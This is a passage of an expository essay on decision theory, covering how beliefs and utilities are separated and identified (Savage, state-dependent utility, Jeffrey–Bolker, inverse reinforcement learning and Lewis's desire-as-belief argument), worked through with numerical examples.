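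Harsanyi's types also show that the separation can accommodate a good deal of dependence between beliefs and utilities. In the example, a company's costs determine its profits and are also its evidence about its rival, so payoffs and beliefs are closely correlated across companies. The model still has separate functions for payoffs and probabilities, and the modeller uses them together to represent the correlation.

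### One model for several goals

Many decisions come in sequences, where each choice affects which choices are available next. The standard model for these is the Markov decision process, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Its transition function represents beliefs, giving the probability of each next situation given the current situation and the action taken. Its reward function represents utilities, giving the immediate value of being in a situation or taking an action there.

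Here is a transition function for an animal leaving its den.

| Place | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Den | Take the valley path | Ford (probability 0.8) or ridge (0.2) |
| Den | Take the hill path | Ridge |
| Ford | Go upstream | Spring |
| Ridge | Go east | Berries |
| Ridge | Go west | Cave |

When the animal is hungry, reaching the berries has a reward of 10 and everything else has a reward of 0. Working backwards, the modeller values the ridge at 10, because the animal can reach the berries by going east from there, and the ford at 0. The hill path is therefore worth 10 and the valley path 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the animal takes the hill path and then goes east.

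When the animal is thirsty, the reward of 10 moves from the berries to the spring. The ford is now worth 10, the ridge nothing and the valley path 8, so the animal takes the valley path instead of the hill path. If a storm is coming and the reward is at the cave, the animal takes the hill path again but turns west at the top. The table stays the same in both cases. If a flood closed the ford, the modeller would change the table and leave the rewards alone.

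An animal that remembered only the average reward from each path would have stored 10 for the hill and 2 for the valley. Those numbers help it choose a path when it is hungry but are useless when it is thirsty, so it would have to try the paths again to learn new averages. Machine learning researchers call a learned transition function a world model, and one reason to build one is that it can be reused when the agent's goals change.

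How far a model can be reused depends on what it contains. An animal that learned its way around while looking for berries may never have noticed the spring, so the table has no row for it. The animal's old goal influenced its beliefs by affecting what it learned. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, describes a similar dependence in machines with limited time to compute. Like most engineers, he treats working out what to believe and deciding what to do as separate components, but he argues that how much effort a machine should put into working out a belief depends on what is at stake.

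His example is a program in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to give a patient an expensive treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition, which may take too long to calculate exactly. The program can estimate it by repeated random sampling, which keeps improving for a long time, or by a simplified model that gives a rough answer sooner. When there is some time to spare, sampling has the higher expected value. If the patient starts to show critical signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes more harmful and the simplified model is better. The program may then reach a different probability for the same condition, given the same symptoms, because the utilities have changed. This isn't wishful thinking, since the harm from delay doesn't push the estimate towards a preferred answer. But independent change, taken strictly, holds only for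 agents that can compute without using time or other resources.

### Sharing beliefs, and agents that have none to share

Participants in a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong raised the general engineering case for separating beliefs from utilities. Wei Dai opened the discussion with *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), asking why human preferences can be divided, even roughly, into something like probabilities and something like utilities. He raised the possibility, without claiming it was likely, that the division is an accident of human evolution and not a feature of all rational minds.

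One commenter replied that beliefs are much easier to use as building blocks for inference, planning and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise when they don't include values. In the example of the two feeding grounds, when the animal sees cloud and revises its probability of rain, that one revision corrects the expected utility of A and of any other patch whose yields in each season it knows. An animal that kept a separate running average for each of twenty patches would have to correct twenty numbers.

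Beliefs are also easier to share when they are kept separate from anyone's aims. Suppose the animal that saw the cloud can communicate with one that missed it. The first animal now puts the probability of rain at 0.7 and prefers A, so it might recommend A. But if the second animal needs only 5 units to survive and cares about nothing else, this is bad advice, because B keeps it alive for certain and A does so only with probability 0.7. The probability of rain, however, is useful to both animals. A commenter in the discussion suggested that there would have been selection pressure for people to have common priors and to differ mostly in their utilities, because a trusted person could then pass on a conclusion without all the evidence for it. Harsanyi's doctrine would then approximate something real, but this was a guess, offered without data.

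Other participants described systems that work without separating beliefs from utilities. A weight on a spring, for example, returns to its resting position after someone pulls it away. The force in the spring varies with how far the weight has moved, so it carries the information that the weight is out of place, and it also moves the weight back. One therefore cannot label one part of the spring as its information and another as its aim.

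A robot vacuum cleaner is harder to classify. One participant noted that a Roomba lifted off the floor will keep turning its wheels. Another, who owned one, said that its sensor could detect a heavily soiled patch and make it spend longer there, but could not detect whether the whole room was clean. It stopped when its battery ran down or he switched it off. The aim of a clean room belonged to him and the manufacturer. The commenter who argued for reusable beliefs accepted such examples, and said that the extra complexity is not worth it for sea slugs and Roombas. This seems right for a machine that only cleans floors, because the advantage of separate beliefs grows with the number of goals they serve.

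One participant said that even a thermostat could be modelled as maximising utility. A critic answered that anyone can do this by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the thermostat does and 0 to everything else. Such a function doesn't help predict what the thermostat will do, because you need to know that already to write the function. The first participant also said that the point is to build a model that behaves the same way as an animal and is easier to understand, and that nobody expects to find a utility function by cutting the animal open.

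That is a fair defence of the model, but it no longer supports any claim about the animal, because the calculations about the season and the sky are just as convenient whether the animal stores probabilities or only averages. Evidence about the animal has to come from cases where the two designs lead to different behaviour. In the den example, suppose an animal comes across the spring when it isn't thirsty, so it gets no reward for going there, and is later made thirsty. If it takes the valley path at the first opportunity, it must have kept some record of where the path leads, separate from how much reward the path has brought.

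## When choices cannot tell a belief from a utility, 1961 onward

Savage's theorem gives an agent just one probability for each state, but it assumes that an outcome is worth the same to her in every state. If utility can vary with the state (economists call this state-dependent utility), many pairs of beliefs and utilities lead to the same choices.

### Two animals that always choose alike

The animal with the two feeding grounds gives a wet season a probability of 0.5, and each unit of food has a utility of 1 for it in either season. A second animal might give a wet season a probability of 0.8 but value food more in a dry season, so that a unit has a utility of 0.625 in a wet season and 2.5 in a dry one.

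| | Wet season | Dry season | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First animal, patch A | 0.5 × 10 | 0.5 × 0 | 5 |
| First animal, patch B | 0.5 × 6 | 0.5 × 6 | 6 |
| Second animal, patch A | 0.8 × 6.25 | 0.2 × 0 | 5 |
| Second animal, patch B | 0.8 × 3.75 | 0.2 × 15 | 6 |

Both animals go to B, and an observer could not tell them apart by offering them other patches. Patch C, for example, yields 10 units in a dry season and nothing in a wet one. It is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the first animal and 0.2 × 25 = 5 to the second, so each is indifferent between A and C. An observer who assumed that food is equally valuable in both seasons would conclude that both animals consider wet and dry seasons equally likely, and would be wrong about the second.

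Anyone can construct such a pair. Take an agent with probabilities p and utilities u, and choose any other probabilities q that are positive in the same states. Then multiply every utility in state i by p_i / q_i. The q's cancel:

Σ q_i × (p_i / q_i) × u(outcome in state i) = Σ p_i × u(outcome in state i)

With q = (0.8, 0.2), the multipliers are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same.

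Watching the animals respond to evidence doesn't separate their beliefs from their utilities either. After early cloud, the first animal values A at 7 and B at 6, so it goes to A. The second raises its probability of rain from 0.8 to about 0.90, values A at about 5.65 and B at about 4.84, and also goes to A. The ratio between the patches is 7 to 6 for both animals because Bayes's rule multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the evidence in that state, and the q's cancel as before.

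Ramsey's coin test has the same weakness. He inferred that a woman believes in heads to degree 1/2 if she doesn't care which side of the coin carries the prize. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that she would be just as indifferent if she gave heads 1/3 and tails 2/3 but valued every prize half as much on tails. Ramsey excluded this possibility by using a proposition that is ethically neutral for her, but her choices between bets cannot confirm that the proposition is neutral.

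The economist Jacques Drèze discussed the problem in 1961. The statistician Herman Rubin remarked on it in 1964, and Kenneth Arrow took it up in his work on insurance, where money plausibly has a different value to someone who has fallen ill. Hunger and a shortage of salt similarly change the value of food.

This is all consistent with Savage's proof. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number preserves the order of the outcomes there, as P3 requires, and keeps the agent's bets independent of the prize, as P4 requires. The theorem identifies a unique probability function among descriptions in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls that restriction a convention that the axioms do not imply.

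Baccelli (2021) concludes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that a theorist could give every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms the same probabilities, such as equal ones for all states, and attribute all their differences to utility. Assuming that people have a common prior therefore does not limit how they bet unless the theorist also restricts how their utilities may vary.

The rescaling changes desires much less than beliefs. In either season, the second animal ranks amounts of food as the first does and is equally willing to take risks with them. The only thing about its desires that the observer cannot determine is how utilities compare between seasons. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify an agent's desires but leave her beliefs essentially unidentified, except in states she treats as impossible, where choices reveal neither.

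### Dollars and yen

The second animal may look contrived, and an observer might reasonably prefer the simpler description. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) gives an example in which neither description is simpler. The states are three possible exchange rates, at which a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three tickets, each paying $1 at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two.

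An observer who takes a dollar to have the same value in every state concludes that she thinks the three rates equally likely. Another observer keeps his accounts in yen. To him, the tickets pay 100 yen at the first rate, 125 at the second and 150 at the third. If a yen has the same value in every state, her indifference means that

q₁ × 100 = q₂ × 125 = q₃ × 150

and only one set of probabilities satisfies this.

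| Exchange rate | Belief if dollars are constant in value | Belief if yen are constant in value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen to the dollar | 1/3 | 0.4054 |
| 125 yen to the dollar | 1/3 | 0.3243 |
| 150 yen to the dollar | 1/3 | 0.2703 |

Both observers have the same evidence and apply the theorem correctly. Schervish and colleagues say that the probability is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome.

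The observer has to know how much she values money in each state before he can infer her beliefs, and he can't learn that from her bets. Knowing where she shops may not be enough either. If she buys everything in Chicago, dollars seem the right unit, but if the dollar is weak in one of the states because American prices have risen, a dollar buys less there and neither currency has a constant value for her.

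### Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation

The best-known example comes from a letter the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes Mr. Smith a surgeon who knows the procedure, which gives his wife a reason to want his opinion. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

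In all of Baccelli's versions of the story, $x has a utility of x to Mr. Smith if his wife lives. The versions differ in the utility $x would have for him if she died.

| How her death would affect him | Utility of $x if she dies | His belief that she will live | What Savage's method yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent answer |
| He becomes ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death ranks as less likely than an impossible event |
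| He is devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| He is downhearted | x / 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4, the condition that changing the prize should not change which event he would rather bet on. Suppose he values $x at x if his wife lives and at √x if she dies. One ticket wins if she lives and someone draws the only red ball from an urn of five. Another wins if she dies. He gives these events probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. When the prize is $100, the first ticket is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the second 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he chooses the first. When the prize is $9, they are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he chooses the second. His beliefs are the same in both cases. It would be odd to call him irrational just because widowhood would make him careful with money, and Baccelli infers that P4 is a condition for the measurement to work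 and not a requirement of reason.

The ascetic husband would give up worldly goods if his wife died, so money would then be a burden to him. A dollar he receives whatever happens is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, so in general he prefers more money to less. Given her death, he prefers less, and this reversal violates P3. A $1 bet on her death has an expected utility of −1/3, while a $1 bet on an impossible event has an expected utility of 0. He would therefore rather bet on the impossible event, and Savage's method would rank that event as more likely than her death.

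The ascetic husband violates P7 as well as P3, although Baccelli states that he violates only P3. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, later proved that P3 follows from the other postulates, so violating it means violating at least one of them. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, confirmed that the proof doesn't need P5 or P6. Under P7, he cannot rank an act below an alternative if he likes each of the act's outcomes, received for certain, at least as much as that alternative. Consider a bet that pays $100 if his wife dies and nothing if she lives. He likes $100 for certain better than nothing, but he values the bet at −100/3, so he ranks it below getting nothing for certain.

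The other two husbands cause more trouble because they satisfy every postulate, so the decision theorist cannot tell from their behaviour that anything is wrong. The devastated husband pays nothing for a ticket that wins if his wife dies, just like a man who is sure she will live. The downhearted husband values $100 if she survives at 50 and $100 if she dies at 25, so the decision theorist reports that he believes her chance of survival is 2/3, when he believes it is 1/2. Mrs. Smith might agree to the operation because of that report.

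Savage replied, as he had about the picnic, that the true outcomes are things like "$50, and she has died". His method then again depends on preferences among impossible acts. Savage thought the problem serious, but according to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), he told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists have denied that there is a problem, since all the rival descriptions predict the same bets. A modeller can even skip the separation and record only the product of probability and utility in each state, which is enough for much of economics. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict what Mr. Smith will do, but it doesn't help Mrs. Smith, who wants to know what he believes. Tsakas gives the similar example of an investor who asks an expert about house prices and doesn't care whether the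 expert is going to buy a house.

### Ways of recovering the beliefs

Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to supplement people's real choices with hypothetical preferences. Suppose Mr. Smith, the downhearted version, is indifferent between a ticket that pays $50 if his wife lives and one that pays $100 if she dies. He might think both results equally likely and value money half as much as a widower, or he might value money equally and think her survival twice as likely as her death. To find out, the theorist asks him to imagine that each result has a stated chance of 1/2 and to compare two lotteries:

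- She lives and he gets $50, or she dies and he gets nothing.
- She lives and he gets nothing, or she dies and he gets $100.

If he is still indifferent, $50 adds as much to his life with her as $100 would add to his life without her. His real bets then show that he gives the two results equal probability. If money were worth the same to him with or without her, he would prefer the lottery with the $100.

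This assumes that he adopts the stated chances. If he might privately adjust them, the theorist can rescale them in the same way as the beliefs. Baccelli reports that comparisons with the same chances on both sides do not identify beliefs uniquely, and that Mr. Smith must also compare prospects such as "$100, and she has lived" with "nothing, and she has died". Nobody can offer him that choice, because it would mean guaranteeing her survival under one option and her death under the other, so the theorist can only ask him which he would prefer. Even then, the devastated husband's belief remains unknown, but his answers show that he ignores bets on her death because he wouldn't care about the money, not because he is sure she will live.

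Drèze relied on agents who can influence the state. Influence can make bets a poor guide to belief, but it also limits the rescaling. An archer who stands to win $100 if he misses the target will miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to his opinion of his aim. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, imagines a manager whose comments about a colleague's employee can set his probability of promotion anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. She praises him if she holds a ticket that pays if he is promoted, and criticizes him if it pays if he is passed over.

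To turn probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2, the observer multiplies them by 1.6 and 0.4. The manager's bets reflect two sets of probabilities, and the same multipliers would have to work for both. They turn 3/4 and 1/4 into 1.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3, and they turn 1/4 and 3/4 into 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7. Both totals stay at 1 only if both multipliers are 1, so the observer can no longer rescale the probabilities this way.

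Drèze accepted the odd implication that an event's subjective probability is precisely defined only when the agent chooses it. His method does not work for Mr. Smith, who cannot affect the operation, or for an economist forecasting a recession. Baccelli also disputes that influence is enough in general. The manager may dislike lying about the employee, and an observer who sees only her bets does not know how much her recommendations lower her utility. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, he shows that when an agent's acts change both her probabilities and her utilities, the two effects can cancel, and she then bets exactly like an agent whose acts change neither.

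Tsakas also uses ordinary bets, but the agent bets on a different event from the one whose probability is being measured. In his example, a man is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value money more if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. He enters a drug trial, and she knows he is equally likely to receive the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks her to bet on which he received, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he does not. His health is fixed within each case, so it cannot distort her comparison of the bets.

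Suppose she thinks that the drug would raise his chances to 40%. Her bets then reveal that she gives the placebo a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 if he recovers and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 if he does not. These must average to the announced 0.5, so her overall probability of recovery, r, satisfies

0.2 × r + 0.6 × (1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 0.25. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1, the belief the experimenter was looking for.

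When there is no drug trial, Tsakas suggests telling her about a doctor who predicts recovery but has an even chance of being a charlatan. The main advantage of such devices over hypothetical preferences is that they are easy to arrange. They require her to update by Bayes's rule, though Tsakas describes an adjustment for people who don't. She must also not care whether her husband had the drug or the placebo, apart from its effect on his health. We can't verify this from her bets, but it is far more plausible than assuming that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

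The simplest method is to ask people what they believe. The decision theorist Robert Nau, as Baccelli quotes him, holds that true probability must be taken as a primitive and learned from what people say. Many economists distrust answers given with no money at stake and would prefer to pay for accuracy, but the payment is itself a bet. Suppose Mr. Smith names a probability r that his wife will live. He starts with $100 and loses $100 × (1 − r)² if she lives or $100 × r² if she dies. If money were worth the same to him in either case, he would do best by naming his real belief. The downhearted husband instead minimises 0.5 × (1 − r)² + 0.25 × r² and says 2/3, the same wrong answer the decision theorist obtained before.

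### Whether any set of choices could be enough

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that a complete solution must use preferences that choices cannot reveal, at least for agents with no influence over the events. The downhearted husband bets exactly like a man who thinks his wife has a 2/3 chance of surviving and values money equally in both cases, so more betting cannot distinguish them. Savage's assumption of constant utility doesn't avoid this problem, because it amounts to claiming that Mr. Smith is indifferent between "$50, and she has lived" and "$50, and she has died", which no choice could reveal.

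Choices may also fail to reveal an agent's beliefs when the agent's bets openly violate P3 or P4, even though the violations give the observer some warning. Baccelli's example is an agent whose utility for $x is x in one state, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Savage's method compares bets across states, but this agent's preferences in different states have too little in common for the comparison to reveal anything about likelihood. Baccelli knows of no theorem that would recover the agent's beliefs from choices alone, though he does not prove that none exists. His case is much stronger for the husbands who satisfy all the postulates.

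Baccelli later qualified the conclusion in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, where he argues that choices can identify the beliefs of some agents who have no influence, provided they don't maximise expected utility. The manager's arithmetic suggests why. If an agent judges bets by their lowest expected value over a range of probabilities, the same multipliers would have to preserve the total for every set of probabilities in the range, and often only multipliers of 1 do. So beliefs are hardest to infer for the agents who best fit the standard formula. Baccelli doesn't find this encouraging for economists who want to rely on choices alone, since they would have to assume that people follow one of these other rules.

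### Inferring rewards when the agent may be irrational

Machine learning researchers face a related difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program has to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, including any mistakes the agent makes.

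Suppose the animal from the earlier example leaves its den, climbs the hill path and turns east to the berries. It may want berries and plan well. It may want to avoid berries and plan so badly that it always does the worst thing for its own goals. Or it may want nothing and have a habit of going that way. Observing the animal in new surroundings cannot rule out any of these explanations, because each can include a planner that produces the same behaviour everywhere. Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the sensible one either, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. For example, a short program can turn any full description of the behaviour into a reward for behaving that way.

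This problem is worse than the economists' problem. Rescaling preserves the second animal's ranking of food, because both descriptions assume that it maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, the observer can no longer tell whether the animal likes berries. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that he needs further assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that he cannot derive them from the animal's behaviour.

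Later results depend on how much the researchers assume. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the observer knows the agent's planner, which chooses better actions more often but not always. They prove that the observer can then recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, had a program learn the planner from simulated behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy more than the method improved it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a slightly wrong assumption about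 the planner can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

People's ratings of an AI system's behavior depend on their beliefs as well as their values, since a rater may give a low rating because she disliked the result or because she misunderstood it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling what the rater believes the system did, and work out when this is enough to determine her values. Their approach would need to know her beliefs to find her values, much as Mrs. Smith's decision theorist needed to know her husband's values to find his beliefs.

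## Theories in which desire depends on belief, 1965 onward

Savage treated a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome whose value to the agent does not depend on her beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that a swimmer may get cramp and even drown. How much someone wants the swim therefore depends on how likely she thinks these accidents are.

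The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already built a theory around this dependence in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In his theory, unlike Savage's, beliefs and desires have the same objects, which are propositions such as "I swim" or "I get cramp". A proposition is a set of possible worlds, and a possible world is a complete way things might be. Every proposition the agent considers possible has both a probability and a desirability, and its desirability is an average over the different ways it could be true:

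V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

The Sᵢ can be any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the weight on each is the agent's probability for it given A. An act is a proposition the agent can make true.

### The swimmer and the lifeguard

Suppose a woman values a day at home at 0, a swim without cramp at 10, a swim in which she gets cramp but reaches the shore at 0, and drowning at −1,000. She thinks that if she swims she has a 0.1 chance of cramp, and that if she gets cramp she has a 0.02 chance of drowning. Then

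V(swim and cramp) = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20

V(swim) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

She now learns that a lifeguard is on duty, which cuts the chance of drowning from cramp to 0.002. The desirability of swimming and getting cramp rises to −2, and that of swimming overall rises to 8.8. She wants the swim more and dreads cramp less, but drowning is still worth −1,000 to her and a swim without cramp is still worth 10. *Supposition and Choice* calls this a doxastic change in expected value, one that comes from a change in belief. If she had instead grown tired of swimming, the change would have been valuational.

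In Jeffrey's theory, beliefs and utilities can change independently only if "utilities" means the values of completely specified possibilities. Even drowning is not completely specified, since a person may care who else is in the water. Broome uses this point against economists who want public policy to respect people's wants but not their mistaken beliefs. Such a policy needs outcomes that people can value without relying on beliefs about what will follow. Broome grants that complete possible worlds might qualify, but nobody chooses between those.

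Because the weights are conditional on the act, Jeffrey's formula can also favour an act that is merely a sign of something good. Broome discusses a game between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If they act differently, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Suppose one twin thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her sister will act as she does. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her choice has no influence on her sister's, and she gets more by acting nastily whatever her sister does. Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to the formula as a guide to choice, but he defends the formula as a measure of value, because she would be right to be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely.

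### What Bolker's theorem leaves open

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. It requires the agent's ranking of propositions to be complete, consistent and continuous, and to satisfy two further axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Averaging requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" never ranks above both or below both. Impartiality makes it possible to test whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose a farmer finds a flood and a drought equally unwelcome and prefers gentle rain to either. If she would be just as glad to hear "gentle rain or a flood" as "gentle rain or a drought", she must think the flood and the drought equally likely. The axiom requires the result to be the same if another proposition replaces gentle rain. Jeffrey admitted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that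 this axiom "is there because we need it".

If the farmer satisfies the axioms, some P and V related by Jeffrey's formula will reproduce her ranking. Unlike in Savage's theory, they are usually not the only ones. Bolker proved that the following pair fits her preferences equally well:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The constants can take any values for which ad − bc is positive, cV(A) + d is positive for every proposition A, and cV(T) + d equals 1 for a proposition T that is certain to be true. The last condition keeps the total probability at 1. The probabilities change unless c is 0, in which case only the zero and unit of V change, as with utilities in Savage's theory.

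Suppose the farmer is sure that the season will bring either rain or drought, and that no news has a desirability of 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the probability of rain becomes 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 1) = 0.625, and its desirability 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Desirability of rain | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of drought | 0.5 | 0.375 |
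| Desirability of drought | −0.5 | −0.667 |

In the second description, the farmer is more hopeful of rain, cares less about getting it and is more afraid of drought. In both descriptions, she prefers news of rain to no news, and no news to news of a drought.

With just two possibilities, this agreement is unremarkable, because she has only rain, drought and "one or the other" to rank, and many other numbers would fit. The full theory requires a much richer set, in which every proposition divides into more specific ones. The ambiguity remains there too, because the new desirability of any proposition is V / (0.5V + 1), which increases with V, so the order never changes.

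Suppose that in the first description rain divides into gentle rain, with a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 1.5, and a flood, with a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −0.5. The flood is as undesirable as the drought and half as likely. In the second description the flood has a probability of 0.1875 and the drought 0.375, so the flood is still half as likely. The farmer's preferences therefore reveal the relative probabilities of things she finds equally desirable, but not whether rain is more likely than drought, because she wants one more than the other. This ambiguity differs from the one created by state-dependent utility, since the desirability of rain already includes any effect that rain has on the value of other things.

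The more extreme the farmer's desirabilities are, the narrower the range of probabilities that fit her preferences. With only rain and drought to consider, c can be anything between −2 and 2, and the probability of rain can be anything between 0 and 1. If she also considers gentle rain, with a desirability of 1.5, c must be greater than −2/3 to keep cV + 1 positive, so the probability of rain must be greater than 1/3. If there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be, c has to be 0, and the farmer's preferences determine her probabilities. Other versions of expected utility theory rule out unlimited utilities because someone could use them to construct a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory can allow them because its agent never has to consider such gambles.

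According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are at least two other ways to get a unique result. James Joyce proposed in 1999 to treat the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely as attitudes in their own right, and to add conditions on them. Richard Bradley showed in 1998 that it is enough to add conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the fair will be cancelled", and some axioms about them.

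Savage obtained unique probabilities by requiring more preferences, including preferences among impossible acts. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions she considers possible, each with the probability she already gives it, and her preferences generally don't determine unique probabilities. Joyce thinks this weaker result is right, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be expected to determine someone's beliefs. The encyclopedia suggests that it may also be a main reason why economists have largely ignored the theory.

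### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Jeffrey's swimmer needs values for the worlds at the end of her calculation as well as beliefs about how likely they are. Some opponents of Hume hold that beliefs can supply those values too. The American philosopher David Lewis discussed their view in *Desire as belief* (1988), which begins with a university department that must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. A voter would much rather work with Neiss but votes for Meane because she believes it would be good for Meane to get the job. According to Hume's opponents, this belief moved her to act against her desires.

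Lewis sided with Hume, but he tried to state the opposing view exactly. For every proposition A there is another, written Å and pronounced "A-halo", which is to the effect that A would be good. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes Å:

V(A) = P(Å)

Lewis called this thesis Desire-as-Belief, and argued that nobody who learns by Bayesian updating can keep satisfying it. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain that Lewis's 1988 proof concerns evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making her certain of anything. As the evidence gets stronger, the probability of Å changes linearly, but the desirability of A doesn't, because it is an average and calculating it involves dividing by the probability of A. Except in trivial cases, the two sides of the equation therefore don't stay equal.

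In 1996 Lewis published a simpler version of the argument:

1. Desire-as-Belief holds now, so V(A) = P(Å).
2. It must still hold if the agent learns that A is true, so her desire for A would then equal P(Å | A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change how much she desires A. This premise is known as Invariance.
4. So P(Å) = P(Å | A), which means that A and Å are probabilistically independent.
5. But ordinary evidence can destroy this independence.

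To see the last step, suppose the voter gives these probabilities, in which the two questions are independent.

| | Good if Meane gets the job | Not good if Meane gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neiss gets the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A well-informed colleague tells her that either Meane will get the job or it would be good if Meane did. This rules out the bottom right cell and leaves a total probability of 0.8. Her probability that it would be good is now 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, but her probability that it would be good given that Meane gets the job is still 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. By Desire-as-Belief, she should want Meane to get the job to degree 0.75, but only to degree 0.6 once she learns that this has happened. This drop violates Invariance. Lewis rejected Desire-as-Belief because the alternative was to give up Bayesian updating.

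### Whether Invariance is true

Invariance is true on the scale used for the swimmer. The desirability of swimming is an average over the ways the swim could turn out, weighted by their probabilities given that she swims. Learning that she will swim does not change those probabilities, so the desirability of swimming is 7 both before and after she learns it.

Jeffrey usually put the zero elsewhere. Whatever the agent has learned, he gave a desirability of 0 to any proposition that is certain to be true, such as "either I swim or I don't", because it is no news to anyone. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to swim or stay at home, she expects a day worth 3.5, and the news that she will swim is worth 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. When she is sure she will swim, the same news is worth 0, so Invariance is false on this scale.

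Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Lewis's argument fails for this reason, because he was working within Jeffrey's theory. They also think it natural for a desire to fade as its object becomes certain. People who are almost sure of surviving the day are not excited to hear that they will, though they would be devastated to hear that they won't. Nobody would pay as much to make something true after learning it was already true. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates says that people desire only what they do not have.

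Lewis had defended Invariance by considering possibilities that are specific in every respect, including what is good in them. He argued that if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer excruciating pain for ever, that would be good by hypothesis. His opinion that pain is not good makes this possibility extremely improbable, but does not affect its value. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this argument requires propositions about their own value, of the form "A is true, B is false, and it would be good if this whole proposition were true". Someone can believe that rain would be good without accepting that any such propositions exist. In 2009, Bradley and Christian List had constructed a framework in which value propositions are only about plain facts. Desire-as-Belief can hold in that framework, which does not require Invariance.

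The two scales rank possible worlds in the same order, so the disagreement is partly about what a "degree of desire" measures. Someone who measures it from a fixed zero, as in the first calculation for the swimmer, still has to answer Lewis. Jeffrey's position is less clear than his choice of zero suggests, because he and Joyce both accept a thesis that implies Invariance, as Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014). Stefánsson himself argues that it fails on the most common interpretations of desirability. He and Bradley think the numbers only represent a ranking, in which case no zero is more correct than another. Their case is therefore stronger as a defence of Hume's opponents than as a proof that Invariance is false in every sense.

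### Degrees of goodness

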